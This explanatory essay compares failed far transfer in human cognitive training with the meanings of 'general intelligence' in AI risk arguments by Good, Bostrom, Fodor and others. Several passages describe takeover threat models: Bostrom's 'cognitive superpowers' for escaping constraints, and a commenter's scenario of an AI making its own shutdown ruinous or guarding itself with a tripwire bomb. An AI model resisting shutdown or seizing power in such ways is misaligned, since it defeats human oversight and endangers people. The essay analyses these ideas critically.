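# Failed Far Transfer in Human Cognitive Training and the Idea of General Intelligence in AI Risk Arguments

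## What is far transfer, and what does it have to do with AI risk?

In psychology, transfer is the effect of practising one task on performance at another. Near transfer is improvement on tasks that closely resemble the one practised, while far transfer is improvement on tasks that share little with it, such as doing better at mathematics because of chess lessons. The idea matters to schools, to the brain-training industry, and to a dispute over whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system that becomes very strong in one field will be strong in the others.

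*Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* (Thompson, Waskom and colleagues, 2013) describes a study in which 20 young adults practised a memory game called dual n-back for about 40 minutes a day, five days a week, over four weeks. Every three seconds, the player hears a letter and sees a square appear in one of eight positions, and responds if the letter or position matches the one from n steps earlier. At 5-back, the player has to keep the last five letters and positions in mind and update both lists each time. The program raised n after a good round and lowered it after a bad one. On average the players rose from about 3-back to about 5-back, and three of them completed rounds at 9-back. Before and after the training they also took a version of Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test in which each question is a grid of patterns with one piece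 missing. Their average score was 13.3 out of 17 before and 13.2 after.

Nineteen other people spent the same weeks learning to follow four moving dots among twelve identical ones. They were an active control group, a comparison group given a different engaging activity to match the trained group's expectations and attention. A third group did no training. Results on Operation Span, a test in which people memorise letters while checking sums, show why such groups are needed. The test resembles dual n-back closely enough that a gain would count as near transfer, and the n-back players' scores rose from 47.4 to 58.5. But the untrained group's scores also rose, from 51.6 to 60.1, probably because they had already practised by taking the test once.

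Psychologists usually report such comparisons as an effect size, which is the difference between groups divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average. This makes results from a 17-point test and a 100-point test comparable. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. In this experiment, the n-back players' reasoning score fell by 0.1 points and the dot-trackers' by 0.3, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. The effect size was therefore about 0.1 in favour of n-back, which is indistinguishable from zero with some twenty people per group. On the n-back game itself, the effect size was well over 2.

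The line between near and far transfer is partly a matter of judgement. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, count studying algebra to get better at geometry as near transfer and studying algebra to get better at Chinese as far transfer, but they acknowledge that some cases are ambiguous. Fradera (2017), in *No “far transfer”*, says that riding a child's BMX bike obviously helps with riding a racing bike, but asks whether it also helps with a motorbike or a helicopter. Fradera also mentions Thorndike and Woodworth's theory, proposed more than a century ago, that practising one task helps with another to the extent that the two share elements.

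A skill can improve enormously and still share few elements with other tasks. *Neural Evidence of Superior Memory* describes two college students in the late 1970s who began with an ordinary memory span of around seven digits and practised for several hundred hours until each could recall more than 80. Their big gains began when they started coding the digits in groups of three or four. *Can short-term memory be trained?* attributes such feats to strategies like this, which rely on long-term memory, and reports little evidence that short-term memory capacity itself grows. A scheme for coding digits would not obviously help with a grid of patterns.

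Training in one mental skill rarely improves dissimilar ones. Yet people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

Both facts appear in the n-back experiment. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, where 0 means no such relation and 1 means a perfect one. Before training, n-back and Raven's scores correlated at 0.50 across the 58 participants, so someone one standard deviation above average at the game was typically half a standard deviation above average at reasoning. Four weeks of training on the game did not raise the reasoning scores, although it would be natural to infer from the correlation that the game and the test draw on one underlying ability, and that exercising it through the game should raise the test score.

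### Four meanings of "general"

Part of the difficulty is that people use the word "general" to mean at least four different things: breadth, a common factor, transfer and learning ability.

Breadth is the range of different tasks a system can do well. A farmer who can deliver a calf, rebuild a gearbox and file a tax return has breadth. Gato, an early example among AI systems, was a single neural network that could play Atari games, caption images, hold a rudimentary conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm. Reed, Żołna and colleagues built it at DeepMind and described it in *A Generalist Agent* (2022). Gato learned 604 tasks, and on more than 450 of them it reached at least half the score of a specialist program.

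*On the Measure of a Model* (2025) gives this sense of the word a formula:

$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[f_M(t)]$$

Here $f_M(t)$ is model M's score on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q describes how likely each task is to come up. The model's generality is its average score over tasks drawn from Q. This definition is attractive because it does not presuppose an inner quantity called intelligence, but an average can hide which tasks a model fails. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) describe two imaginary agents that both average 0.625. One solves the easy problems of every kind and fails the hard ones, while the other fails every problem of one kind, easy or hard. They would call the first more general, because they take generality to mean covering all tasks up to some level of difficulty,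 even a low one.

The same thing has happened with real systems on a well-known benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to score AI models, which consists of 57 Atari video games. By 2020 the best programs beat the human reference score on 51 or 52 of the games, sometimes more than tenfold, but often learned nothing on the rest. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) introduced a program of the same name, the first to beat the human score on all 57. Beating the human score on those last few games was a real gain in breadth, but it would barely raise an average dominated by tenfold scores.

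A common factor is a single statistical dimension that summarises correlated scores on many tests. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) explains it with physical fitness. People who do well at one event, such as a sprint, a marathon, a swim or a set of sit-ups, tend to do well at the others, so one number per person summarises much of the results. This does not mean that a very fit person can handle any physical task, including one at the bottom of the sea. Human scores on mental tests follow the same pattern. Psychologists call a positive correlation among all the tests in a set a positive manifold, and they call the common factor in human mental test scores g.

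Unlike breadth, a common factor is a property of a population. As Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out, g describes the sample of people who took the tests and does not measure how general any one of them is. If everyone had identical scores, there would be no g to find, however versatile they all were. The counterpart for AI models would be a ranking that stays much the same across benchmarks, but rankings can change. In a competition for programs that play many video games, the organisers found that different algorithms did best on different games, as one would expect if the common factor is weak.

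Transfer, by contrast, concerns what happens to one ability when another improves, as with the BMX rider on a racing bike. In AI models it usually involves two stages of training. Pretraining is the first and broadest stage, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data. Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on narrower material. Gato's pretraining included recordings of a robot arm putting a red block on a blue one. Reed and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 500 demonstrations of a new task, putting a blue block on a green one, and it succeeded 60% of the time. A program that learned the new task from scratch succeeded 0.5% of the time. This is a large effect, but it is near transfer, since both tasks consist of stacking blocks with the same arm. Pretraining did not help a smaller version of Gato play Boxing, an Atari game that Reed and colleagues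 had kept out of the pretraining data, even though the data included dozens of other Atari games. A network starting from random settings seemed to do better. Reed and colleagues suspected that Boxing looked too different from everything else in the data.

Learning ability is how efficiently a system acquires a new skill. Chollet argues that "intelligence" should mean this. ARC Prize, an organisation that publishes tests for AI systems, agrees, and in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* it defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. For example, a person can sit down at an unfamiliar video game with no instructions and work out the goal by trying things. ARC-AGI-3 consists of games like that, and according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the score depends on how many actions a player needed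 as well as whether the player finished.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) gives a machine example, AlphaZero, a program that learned board games through reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model tries tasks and is adjusted toward attempts that score well. AlphaZero began with the rules of a game and random moves, played against itself, and used the outcome of each game as its score. In chess it overtook Stockfish, then a champion program, after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised processors producing practice games. The same method worked for shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Chollet objects to results of this sort because developers can produce almost any level of skill with enough practice data. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play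 and beat top human players, but within days of its public release ordinary players had found ways to beat it reliably.

### Having one without another

Suppose a company trains a separate model for each of a thousand tasks and adds a switch that sends each request to the right model. The product has great breadth but no transfer, because nothing one model learns reaches the others. It is useless on a new task until somebody trains another model. AlphaZero was a smaller example. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, so the chess model gained nothing from the Go model's training.

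Reed and colleagues trained a single network that succeeded on 50 simulated robot tasks 96.6% of the time. They first trained 50 specialists, one per task, and then trained the network on recordings of all of them. Its breadth came from the specialists, and the success rate alone does not show whether practice on one task helped with another.

Some published scales combine breadth and transfer in a single measure. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out a five-level scale of generality by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. At the lowest level, an agent masters one task, such as a single game, and cannot transfer its abilities even to closely related domains. At the next level, it masters a family of related tasks, such as board games. A product that packaged three separately trained board-game programs would have the breadth of the second level but the first level's lack of transfer.

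The n-back players are a case of correlation without transfer. This is possible because a correlation compares different people at one moment, whereas a training study compares the same people before and after training. Why correlation occurs without transfer in humans is a question about g, and it has several competing answers.

A newborn child can learn but has hardly any breadth of skill. Skill can also exist without the ability to learn. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not have learned draughts. Chollet uses chess to explain why people easily forget this. Nobody is born knowing how to play, so a person who plays well must have learned, using abilities that would also help them learn many other things. We can therefore infer general ability from chess skill in a person, but not necessarily in a program, which may have acquired the skill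 in another way.

### The connection to AI risk

A scalar is a quantity that a single number fully describes, such as temperature. The weather is not a scalar, although a forecaster could summarize it with a score out of ten. People who talk about AI "passing the human level" treat intelligence as if it were a scalar. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a score for general intelligence but acknowledges that no single scalar, including its own score, can fully capture it.

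Some arguments about AI risk assume that a system strong in one domain will be strong in all of them. For example, they infer that a system that writes software better than any human engineer will soon also be better than people at persuasion, strategy and hiding what it is doing. The strength of that inference depends on the sense in which the system is general. If transfer is strong, training in programming would itself improve the other abilities. If the system learns well but transfers little, it would gain them once it had a chance to practise them. If a common factor links abilities across existing models, skill at programming would be statistical evidence of the other abilities in similar models. If the system is general only in the sense that it can do many things, its skill at programming would not support the inference, and somebody would have to test each ability separately.

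## Which AI risk arguments need intelligence to be a single quantity?

The idea of an "intelligence explosion" comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good wrote that once a machine is good enough, people can use it to design a better one, and an explosion will follow. This original version of the argument only requires the machine to be good at designing machines.

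Good's later and more famous version requires much more. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would design better machines than people can, and those would design better ones still. This version assumes breadth, with machine design as only one of the many activities included. Good did not need a number for intelligence. He also thought mental abilities were separate enough that machines could be better at some and people at others. In a passage from organism.earth's collection of his quotations, he gives machines the advantage in speed and accuracy of routine calculation, and people the advantage in imagination.

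The weak point in Good's argument is the word "better", because a machine that excels at designing machines might build a successor that is better only at designing machines. Good concluded that the intelligence explosion would leave human intelligence far behind, which requires gains in science, strategy, persuasion and other fields. For those gains to occur, skill at machine design must transfer to those fields, the machines must be able to learn them, or somebody must build the successors to be good at them.

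### Bostrom's equation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He compares humanity's future position with that of the gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas. His definition of superintelligence resembles Good's: an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. To ask how quickly a machine might go from the human level to that one, he uses an equation:

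$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

I is the system's intelligence, and dI/dt is the rate at which it rises. O is "optimisation power", the effort that engineers, or the system itself, put into making it smarter. R is "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, lists his three speeds of takeoff: slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days).

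The explosion comes from letting O depend on I. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, works through the simplest case. Suppose the effort is αI + β, where β is the contribution of outside researchers and α is how much the system contributes per unit of its own intelligence. If recalcitrance stays at a constant k, then

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\alpha I + \beta}{k}$$

and intelligence grows exponentially. Once the system does most of the work, its intelligence doubles in a fixed time of about 0.69k/α. With k = 1 and α = 0.69 per year, for example, it doubles every year. But the result depends on recalcitrance staying put. If the easy improvements come first and each further one is harder to find, R might rise in proportion to I as well. The rate of gain then levels off at a constant, so the system gains the same amount each year and there is no explosion.

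Benthall also points out that Bostrom provides no units for any of the three terms. This matters because the choice of unit can change how intelligence appears to grow. In the online discussion of *Superintelligence 6*, one reader asks how much smarter a computer becomes when it gets twice as fast. It might be twice as smart, because it can calculate twice as many square roots in the same time, or smarter by a fixed amount, because it can forecast the weather a fixed number of days further ahead. If computers double in speed every year, their intelligence grows exponentially if measured in square roots and linearly if measured in days of forecast.

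So the equation needs a scalar with a meaningful unit, not just a ranking of minds from less to more intelligent. A common factor would not supply that unit, because it only places each member of a population relative to the others. But Bostrom could give up the exponential curve and keep the underlying worry that a system might surpass people at many important tasks within weeks. We could check that by listing the tasks and recording the date when the system surpassed people at each one.

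The book also describes superintelligence as having more than one dimension. *Superintelligence 5*, another guide from the reading group, covers a chapter on the different ways an intelligence can be "super", such as being very fast or consisting of a great many minds working together.

### From the village idiot to Einstein

Bostrom borrowed another picture from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky's scale of intelligence runs from mice and chimpanzees, through humans, to minds far beyond ours. The village idiot and Einstein, whom people tend to place at the bottom and top of the scale, are very close together on it. An AI that took years to get from mouse to chimpanzee might therefore pass the whole human range before anyone noticed it was getting close.

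This argument also needs intelligence to be a single quantity, because it compares distances. "The gap between two people is tiny compared with the gap between a person and a mouse" means little unless both gaps lie along the same line. The argument also requires AI to move along that line, but a system that does algebra better than Einstein and handles a kitchen worse than the village idiot has no place on it.

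Part of the argument still holds if we apply it to one ability at a time. For a given skill, the range from a poor human performer to the best one may be narrow compared with what is physically possible, in which case an AI could cross it quickly. But AI might cross the human range for persuasion ten years after it crosses the range for programming, which would give people more warning than Yudkowsky's picture suggests.

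### A few strategic skills

Other versions of the argument require only skills that would help a system gain power. Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers": improving intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. He argues that an AI with these skills could escape its constraints and gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a technological lead large enough to dominate the world. The list leaves out most of what people do with their minds. Benthall narrows it further, arguing that an intelligence explosion requires only the skills involved in improving intelligence.

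One commenter on *Superintelligence 6* goes further and imagines a takeover by a system without general intelligence. A stock-trading AI could arrange its investments so that shutting it down would ruin many powerful institutions, while leaving it alone would make them money. A military AI could protect itself with a bomb on a tripwire. In the commenter's view, a system could take over if it had great skill in one field that matters to civilisation and could outwit anyone who tried to stop it. The second requirement may be demanding, because people could respond with court orders, power cuts, new laws or sabotage, and a system that could handle all of those would already have fairly broad abilities.

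The arguments use "general" in different senses:

| Argument | What has to be true of the AI | Sense of "general" | Needs a scalar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1959 | It designs machines well | None | No |
| Good, 1965 | It beats people at every intellectual activity | Breadth | No |
| Bostrom's equation | One quantity both rises and speeds up its own rise | A common factor, treated as a quantity with units | Yes |
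| Yudkowsky's scale | It moves along the line that separates mice from people | A common factor across species | Yes |
| A few strategic skills | It beats people at research, hacking, persuasion and the like | Breadth over a short list | No |
| "Good at AI research, so soon good at everything" | Gains in one field reach the others, or it picks up new fields quickly | Transfer or learning ability | No |

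### The charge of equivocation

James Fodor argued in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, posted in 2018, that Bostrom's case in *Superintelligence* works only because the word "intelligence" changes meaning. Fodor finds three conceptions in the book: broad competence, or the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that people can do; a single measurable quantity, something like IQ; and planning skill, which covers prediction and choosing means to an end.

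Fodor's main example is Bostrom's argument for an intelligence explosion. Bostrom says that a superintelligence would be better than people at building AI, because building AI is one of the things human minds do. This treats intelligence as broad competence. Bostrom then models intelligence as growing in proportion to its current level, which treats it as a single quantity. Fodor argues that if intelligence is a mixture of distinct abilities, there is no single variable to put into the growth equation. If it is a single quantity of abstract reasoning power, the equation makes sense, but a machine could have a great deal of that power and still be bad at building AI. Fodor finds it easy to imagine, for example, a machine that passes IQ tests but is useless at AI research.

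Fodor finds the same shift between broad competence and planning skill elsewhere in the book. Broad competence would include all six superpowers, more or less by definition, but planning skill alone would not enable a machine to use language or manipulate people. When Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could have any goal, even one as absurd as filling the universe with paperclips, Fodor thinks Bostrom means planning skill. A mind with broad competence could also ponder moral dilemmas and examine its own desires, and Fodor thinks it very unlikely that such a mind would keep pursuing paperclips.

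Fodor rates how likely each outcome is under each conception of intelligence. He rates a quick takeoff as likely if intelligence is a single quantity, highly unlikely if it is broad competence, and unclear if it is planning skill. He rates the full set of superpowers as highly likely under broad competence and highly unlikely under the other two conceptions. Absurd goals are likely only if intelligence is planning skill. No conception makes all the outcomes likely, which Fodor considers fatal to the argument. He admits that the ratings are vague and subjective.

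The objection to the takeoff is the easiest to answer. A commenter on Fodor's post replied that whether intelligence is a single quantity is irrelevant, because an AI could improve itself on several variables at once. Several abilities can indeed grow faster and faster if improving one helps improve the others, but the commenter gave no reason to think that the abilities involved work this way.

A simpler repair is to define I as skill at AI research only. The equation then has its single variable, and a machine with a high I cannot, by definition, be useless at building AI. I still has no unit, but researchers could choose one, such as the time the system takes to reach a given improvement. The repair creates a problem later in the argument, because a rise in I no longer implies a rise in persuasion or strategy. A defender of Bostrom has to show separately that those abilities would follow.

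Benthall narrows the question to one skill, prediction, and asks how a system could get better at it by modifying itself. It could make its calculations more accurate until they were perfect, and faster up to the limit of its hardware. It could improve its starting assumptions only by learning from data, which it would have to get from the outside world. Benthall concludes that a system could not set off an intelligence explosion by rewriting its own code alone. He acknowledges that the argument is not decisive. It also leaves out that AI developers constantly buy hardware and collect data, and that a capable system could help with both.

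Müller and Cannon (2021) also raise the objection about goals in a peer-reviewed paper, *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They reduce the standard argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, which philosophers call the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think each premise is true, but in a different sense of "intelligence". Loss of control requires general intelligence of the kind humans have, but more of it. Orthogonality holds for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. A chess program has that ability to a superhuman degree, but it has no information about anything beyond the board, and they ask how it would ever act outside it. A general intelligence could, but they expect that it could also reflect on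 its goals and revise them, as people do.

Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that being able to reflect on a goal does not give a system a reason to drop it. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers switching its goal to preserving ecosystems. Its only criterion for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips, and switching would produce fewer, so it keeps its original goal. It might understand human ethics perfectly well and not care. Häggström accepts that the question reopens if moral realism is true, meaning that there are moral facts that hold regardless of what anyone wants.

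*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues against orthogonality on biological grounds. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence has values built in. This is a good reason to doubt that intelligence and values develop separately, but a weaker reason to expect an AI's values to suit us. AI training is very different from evolution, and evolution has produced many clever animals that are indifferent to human welfare.

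Fodor is right that Bostrom defines intelligence broadly and then uses a growth equation that does not fit that definition. But this does not refute Bostrom's conclusion, because a defender can use "intelligence" to mean broad competence throughout, and broad competence includes the superpowers. Two disputes remain that are not about the meaning of "intelligence": whether skill at AI research would speed up progress in the other abilities, and whether a mind that understands ethics would come to care about it.

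### Minds without a ladder

The technology writer Kevin Kelly rejects the idea that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his site The Technium, he asks the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel. Nobody has evidence for any such ranking. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person can do, but it is dim in other ways. Kelly concludes that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless.

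Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, accepts that intelligence may have many dimensions but not that the phrase is meaningless. Playing centre field in baseball takes running, throwing, accurate hitting and powerful hitting, among other things. Every major-league centre fielder is nevertheless far better at it than the post's author, because he is better at each part. Häggström uses the same idea when he says that a more intelligent agent is higher on at least one dimension and lower on none. In symbols, if $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the levels of two minds on ability i, then A is more intelligent than B when

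$$a_i \geq b_i \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{and } a_i > b_i \text{ for at least one}$$

This needs no total score and no exchange rate between abilities. The price is that it leaves many pairs unranked, including people and squirrels.

One mind is more likely to beat another at every ability if abilities are positively correlated. If ten abilities varied independently, the chance that one of two randomly chosen people would beat the other on all ten would be 1 in 512. The evidence on correlation therefore matters even to someone who no longer treats intelligence as a single quantity.

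Kelly also argues that no single machine will do everything better than people, because engineers always face trade-offs and a machine that does everything will do nothing as well as a specialist. He notes that after 200 years of industry, no one machine beats an average person at every physical task. But trade-offs limit what a designer can do with a fixed amount of memory and computing power. A system with far more of both could still beat a smaller one at everything.

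Yudkowsky agrees that intelligence is not a scalar. He and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would kill humanity. On the book's website, they answer no to the question *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* They also accept that more computing power may not always produce a smarter system, and that more intelligence may not always bring more power. But they say that humans far outstrip chimpanzees even though animal intelligence is not a scalar either, and that a similar gap could open between AI and us.

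This works well as an answer to Kelly because it shows that one kind of mind can end up with overwhelming power over another even if nobody can rank the two on every ability. Its value as evidence about AI depends on what caused the gap. The economist Robin Hanson, interviewed in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), says that an individual human without culture would not be much more capable than a chimpanzee. In his account, modest improvements in watching, copying and talking to others took our ancestors past a threshold, after which they could accumulate discoveries over generations. If he is right, the gap is better evidence about what happens when many brains pool what they learn than about the power of a single brain. AI systems can also pool what they learn, so this explanation is not reassuring.

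Hanson sees intelligence as a large collection of tools, most of them useful for only some tasks. He argues by analogy with industry, schooling and competition between firms, where most of the value comes from many specific tools and little from the few very general ones. Innovation follows the same pattern. The best locomotives, for example, got faster and more efficient mostly in small steps. If intelligence is like this, no single insight will suddenly make a machine better at everything. He recalls that some people in the 1960s expected a machine that could play chess to be able to do anything, because they did not appreciate how varied other tasks were.

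This counts against a takeoff in which a single project gets far ahead of the rest of the world very quickly. A system could still become broad by collecting thousands of specific tools. In the same interview, Hanson estimated that human-level AI was at least a century away. Progress since then has made that look far too long, but his point about tools does not depend on the date.

### LeCun, Hassabis and Drexler

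Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast in December 2025 that general intelligence does not exist. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* (2025) reports his argument and the reply from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. LeCun said human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. We are bad at chess, for example, because we cannot hold enough possible sequences of moves in memory, he said. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but said a brain can in principle learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. He found it amazing that people had invented chess at all with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

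LeCun and his co-authors replied two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that what a brain could learn with unlimited time and memory is irrelevant, because nobody has either. With limited time and memory, they say, people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is good at chess only by comparison with other people. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is best for every problem.

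Much of this dispute is about which of two things the word should mean. Hassabis means learning ability, while Goldfeder and colleagues mean breadth, measured against every possible problem. The risk arguments do not need breadth on that scale. An AI competing with people would have to beat them only at the problems that matter in that contest, even if it were hopeless at the rest. The theorem does little to weaken these arguments because it covers every conceivable problem, including those with no pattern to learn.

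Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to replace the goal of artificial general intelligence with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence". They define this as a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and at useful tasks beyond human reach, and they would measure it by how quickly it learns. Given time to learn, such a system would meet Good's 1965 definition. The proposal therefore keeps the part of "general" that Good's argument uses, even though it comes from sceptics. Goldfeder and colleagues do expect specialised systems to do the work, and say that the AI that folds proteins should not also fold the laundry. LeCun has a different reason for not fearing superintelligence, which is that he thinks being intelligent does not make a system want to dominate.

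Specialisation does matter when asking who or what would hold all these abilities. In *Why intelligence isn’t a thing*, the engineer Eric Drexler distinguishes having skills from being able to learn new ones. In people the two usually come together, but AI developers usually train a system before deploying it, so they can control what it learns. Drexler also argues that AI as a whole is a pool of resources. Some models solve mathematics problems and others design proteins, and a company can combine, copy or replace them. He sees no sign of the pool becoming one being with one will.

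Drexler disputes an assumption that Good and Bostrom share, that a single agent will have the superhuman abilities. The pool of AI systems could cover an enormous range of tasks without any such agent. But Drexler still allows for rapid improvement. He writes that AI research is a set of tasks and that AI systems perform more and more of them, so the feedback in Bostrom's equation could run through the pool as a whole. He also accepts that people could build powerful agents, though he thinks they would gain surprisingly little by it.

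### Why the same data are read two ways

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) traces many of these disagreements to two views that researchers seldom state. Realists hold that intelligence is one universal capacity, which different systems have to different degrees. Pluralists hold that it is many capacities, each tied to a particular body and environment, and that no common standard can rank them. The paper treats these views as the ends of a spectrum. For example, a researcher might believe in a universal capacity but, because nobody knows how to measure it, still test each field separately.

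A formula by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter shows what is at stake. They define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} w_\mu V_\mu^\pi$$

Here E is a set of environments, $V_\mu^\pi$ is how well the agent does in environment μ, and $w_\mu$ is the weight given to that environment. The sum is always a single number. A realist takes the number to measure something real, while a pluralist points out that somebody had to choose the weights. For example, desert ants find their way home by keeping track of the distance and direction they have walked, which works in open desert but would fail in a forest full of obstacles. The ant's method would therefore score well if deserts had most of the weight and badly if forests did.

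Realists and pluralists also interpret scaling laws differently. These laws describe how AI models improve smoothly as developers add computing power and data. The models get better at many kinds of task together, which suggests to a realist that a single capacity is growing. Oldenburg and colleagues give the example of a 2023 paper by Microsoft researchers, which described GPT-4 as an early and incomplete form of general intelligence because it did well in so many fields. A pluralist thinks that very large datasets contain patterns useful for many separate tasks, and that the model learns them side by side. Oldenburg and colleagues cite the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell for this view. She repeats an old joke that the first monkey to climb a tree could have claimed progress towards landing on the moon.

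Realists and pluralists also interpret failures differently. When a model plans badly, realists tend to see a missing part that engineers will add, while pluralists see evidence that the model works quite differently from a mind. Neither reading is unreasonable, because scores on many tests would rise whether a single capacity were growing or developers were training their models on a wide range of material at once.

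According to Oldenburg and colleagues, the two views also lead to different fears. Realists worry most about a superintelligent agent, while pluralists worry most about separate harms in separate fields, such as biased software in criminal courts. This may be true of many researchers, but not of Yudkowsky and Soares, who deny that intelligence is a scalar and fear superintelligence more than almost anyone. Häggström also holds both positions.

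Rising scores cannot settle whether intelligence is a single capacity, but training experiments could help. Training only one ability should improve the others if they all depend on a single capacity, but not if they depend on separate ones. Psychologists have been running such experiments on people for more than a century.

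## Does practising one mental skill make people more capable in general?

In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901), Thorndike and Woodworth tested schools' claim that their exercises improved pupils' general powers of attention and accuracy. They trained people in one narrow skill and measured the effect on similar ones. In one experiment, people guessed the areas of about 125 pieces of paper cut into various shapes. They then practised on rectangles, checking the true area after each guess, and finally guessed the original pieces again. One participant, Br., finished the practice with an average error of about 3 square centimetres. But on triangles, circles and irregular shapes of similar size, Br.'s average error fell only from 22.5 to 18.7. In two of the six cases, the errors on these other shapes grew.

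The exception was a participant called Be., whose average error on the other shapes fell from 28.0 to 5.2. Be. had noticed a tendency to guess too low and made a habit of correcting for it, which helps with triangles as much as with rectangles. This habit is an example of the shared elements, or "identical elements", on which Thorndike and Woodworth based their theory of transfer.

Thorndike and Woodworth found much the same with words. Five people practised marking every word on a page that contained both an e and an s, and took tests before and after on other pairs of letters, misspelled words and capital As. Eight other people took three of the tests twice with no practice in between, an early use of an untrained comparison group. The trained people's accuracy improved most when the pair included an e or an s and the page was laid out like the practice pages. In a longer trial, one person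 spent about 250 minutes marking English verbs, which cut the time needed by 30% and halved the errors. On other parts of speech, that person became only 3 or 4% faster, and the errors rose from 15 to 50.

Thorndike and Woodworth admitted that these were rough experiments on a handful of people. Their theory also makes no prediction unless researchers say in advance what the shared elements are, because whenever practice on one task improves performance on another, someone can find an element the two tasks share afterwards.

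A century later, Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argued that psychologists were still comparing "apples and oranges", because transfer can be far in several ways at once. Of the nine dimensions they listed, three concern what the learner carries over: how general the skill is, whether the gain is in speed, accuracy or approach, and whether the learner has to remember to use the skill without a prompt. The other six concern the distance between the training and the test: subject matter, place, time, purpose, social setting, and modality, such as speech or writing. When a pupil learns percentages in class and uses them in a shop a year later, the transfer is far in place, time and purpose, but not in subject matter. When people practise a memory game and then take a reasoning test for the same researchers, the task is mostly what changes.

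Barnett and Ceci concluded that estimating a single effect size for far transfer is misguided. They would be right if results differed widely between kinds of training, and later researchers were able to check whether they did.

### Working memory

Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind while using it, as when adding up a bill without paper. People with more of it tend to do better on reasoning tests. One explanation is that both abilities depend on how many items a person can keep in mind at once. If so, training that raised that limit should also improve reasoning.

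In 2008, Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues concluded that people could raise their fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, without practising the tests that measure it. A lot of earlier evidence had suggested that fluid intelligence hardly changes after childhood. Their volunteers practised dual n-back, the game of letters and squares that Thompson and colleagues later used, for about 25 minutes a day. Four groups trained for 8, 12, 17 or 19 days, and each had an untrained group for comparison. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* reports that the trained people improved more than the others on tests like Raven's matrices, and that training explained about 7% of the variance in the results. The groups that trained for longer gained more.

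But the control groups were not active, so effort or expectation could explain the gain. Thomas Redick and colleagues therefore ran a randomised, placebo-controlled experiment in 2013 and found no evidence that intelligence improved. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) lists this experiment among several replications in which large early effects shrank or disappeared.

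Thompson and colleagues got the same result on matrices in the same year, and also found no improvement in reading skills, processing speed or other forms of working memory. The players did get better at n-back itself, and kept that skill for at least six months. *Working memory training in healthy young adults* (Clark, Lawlor-Savage and Goghari, 2017) compared six weeks of online training with practice in processing speed and with no training, and its results also supported the hypothesis of no effect.

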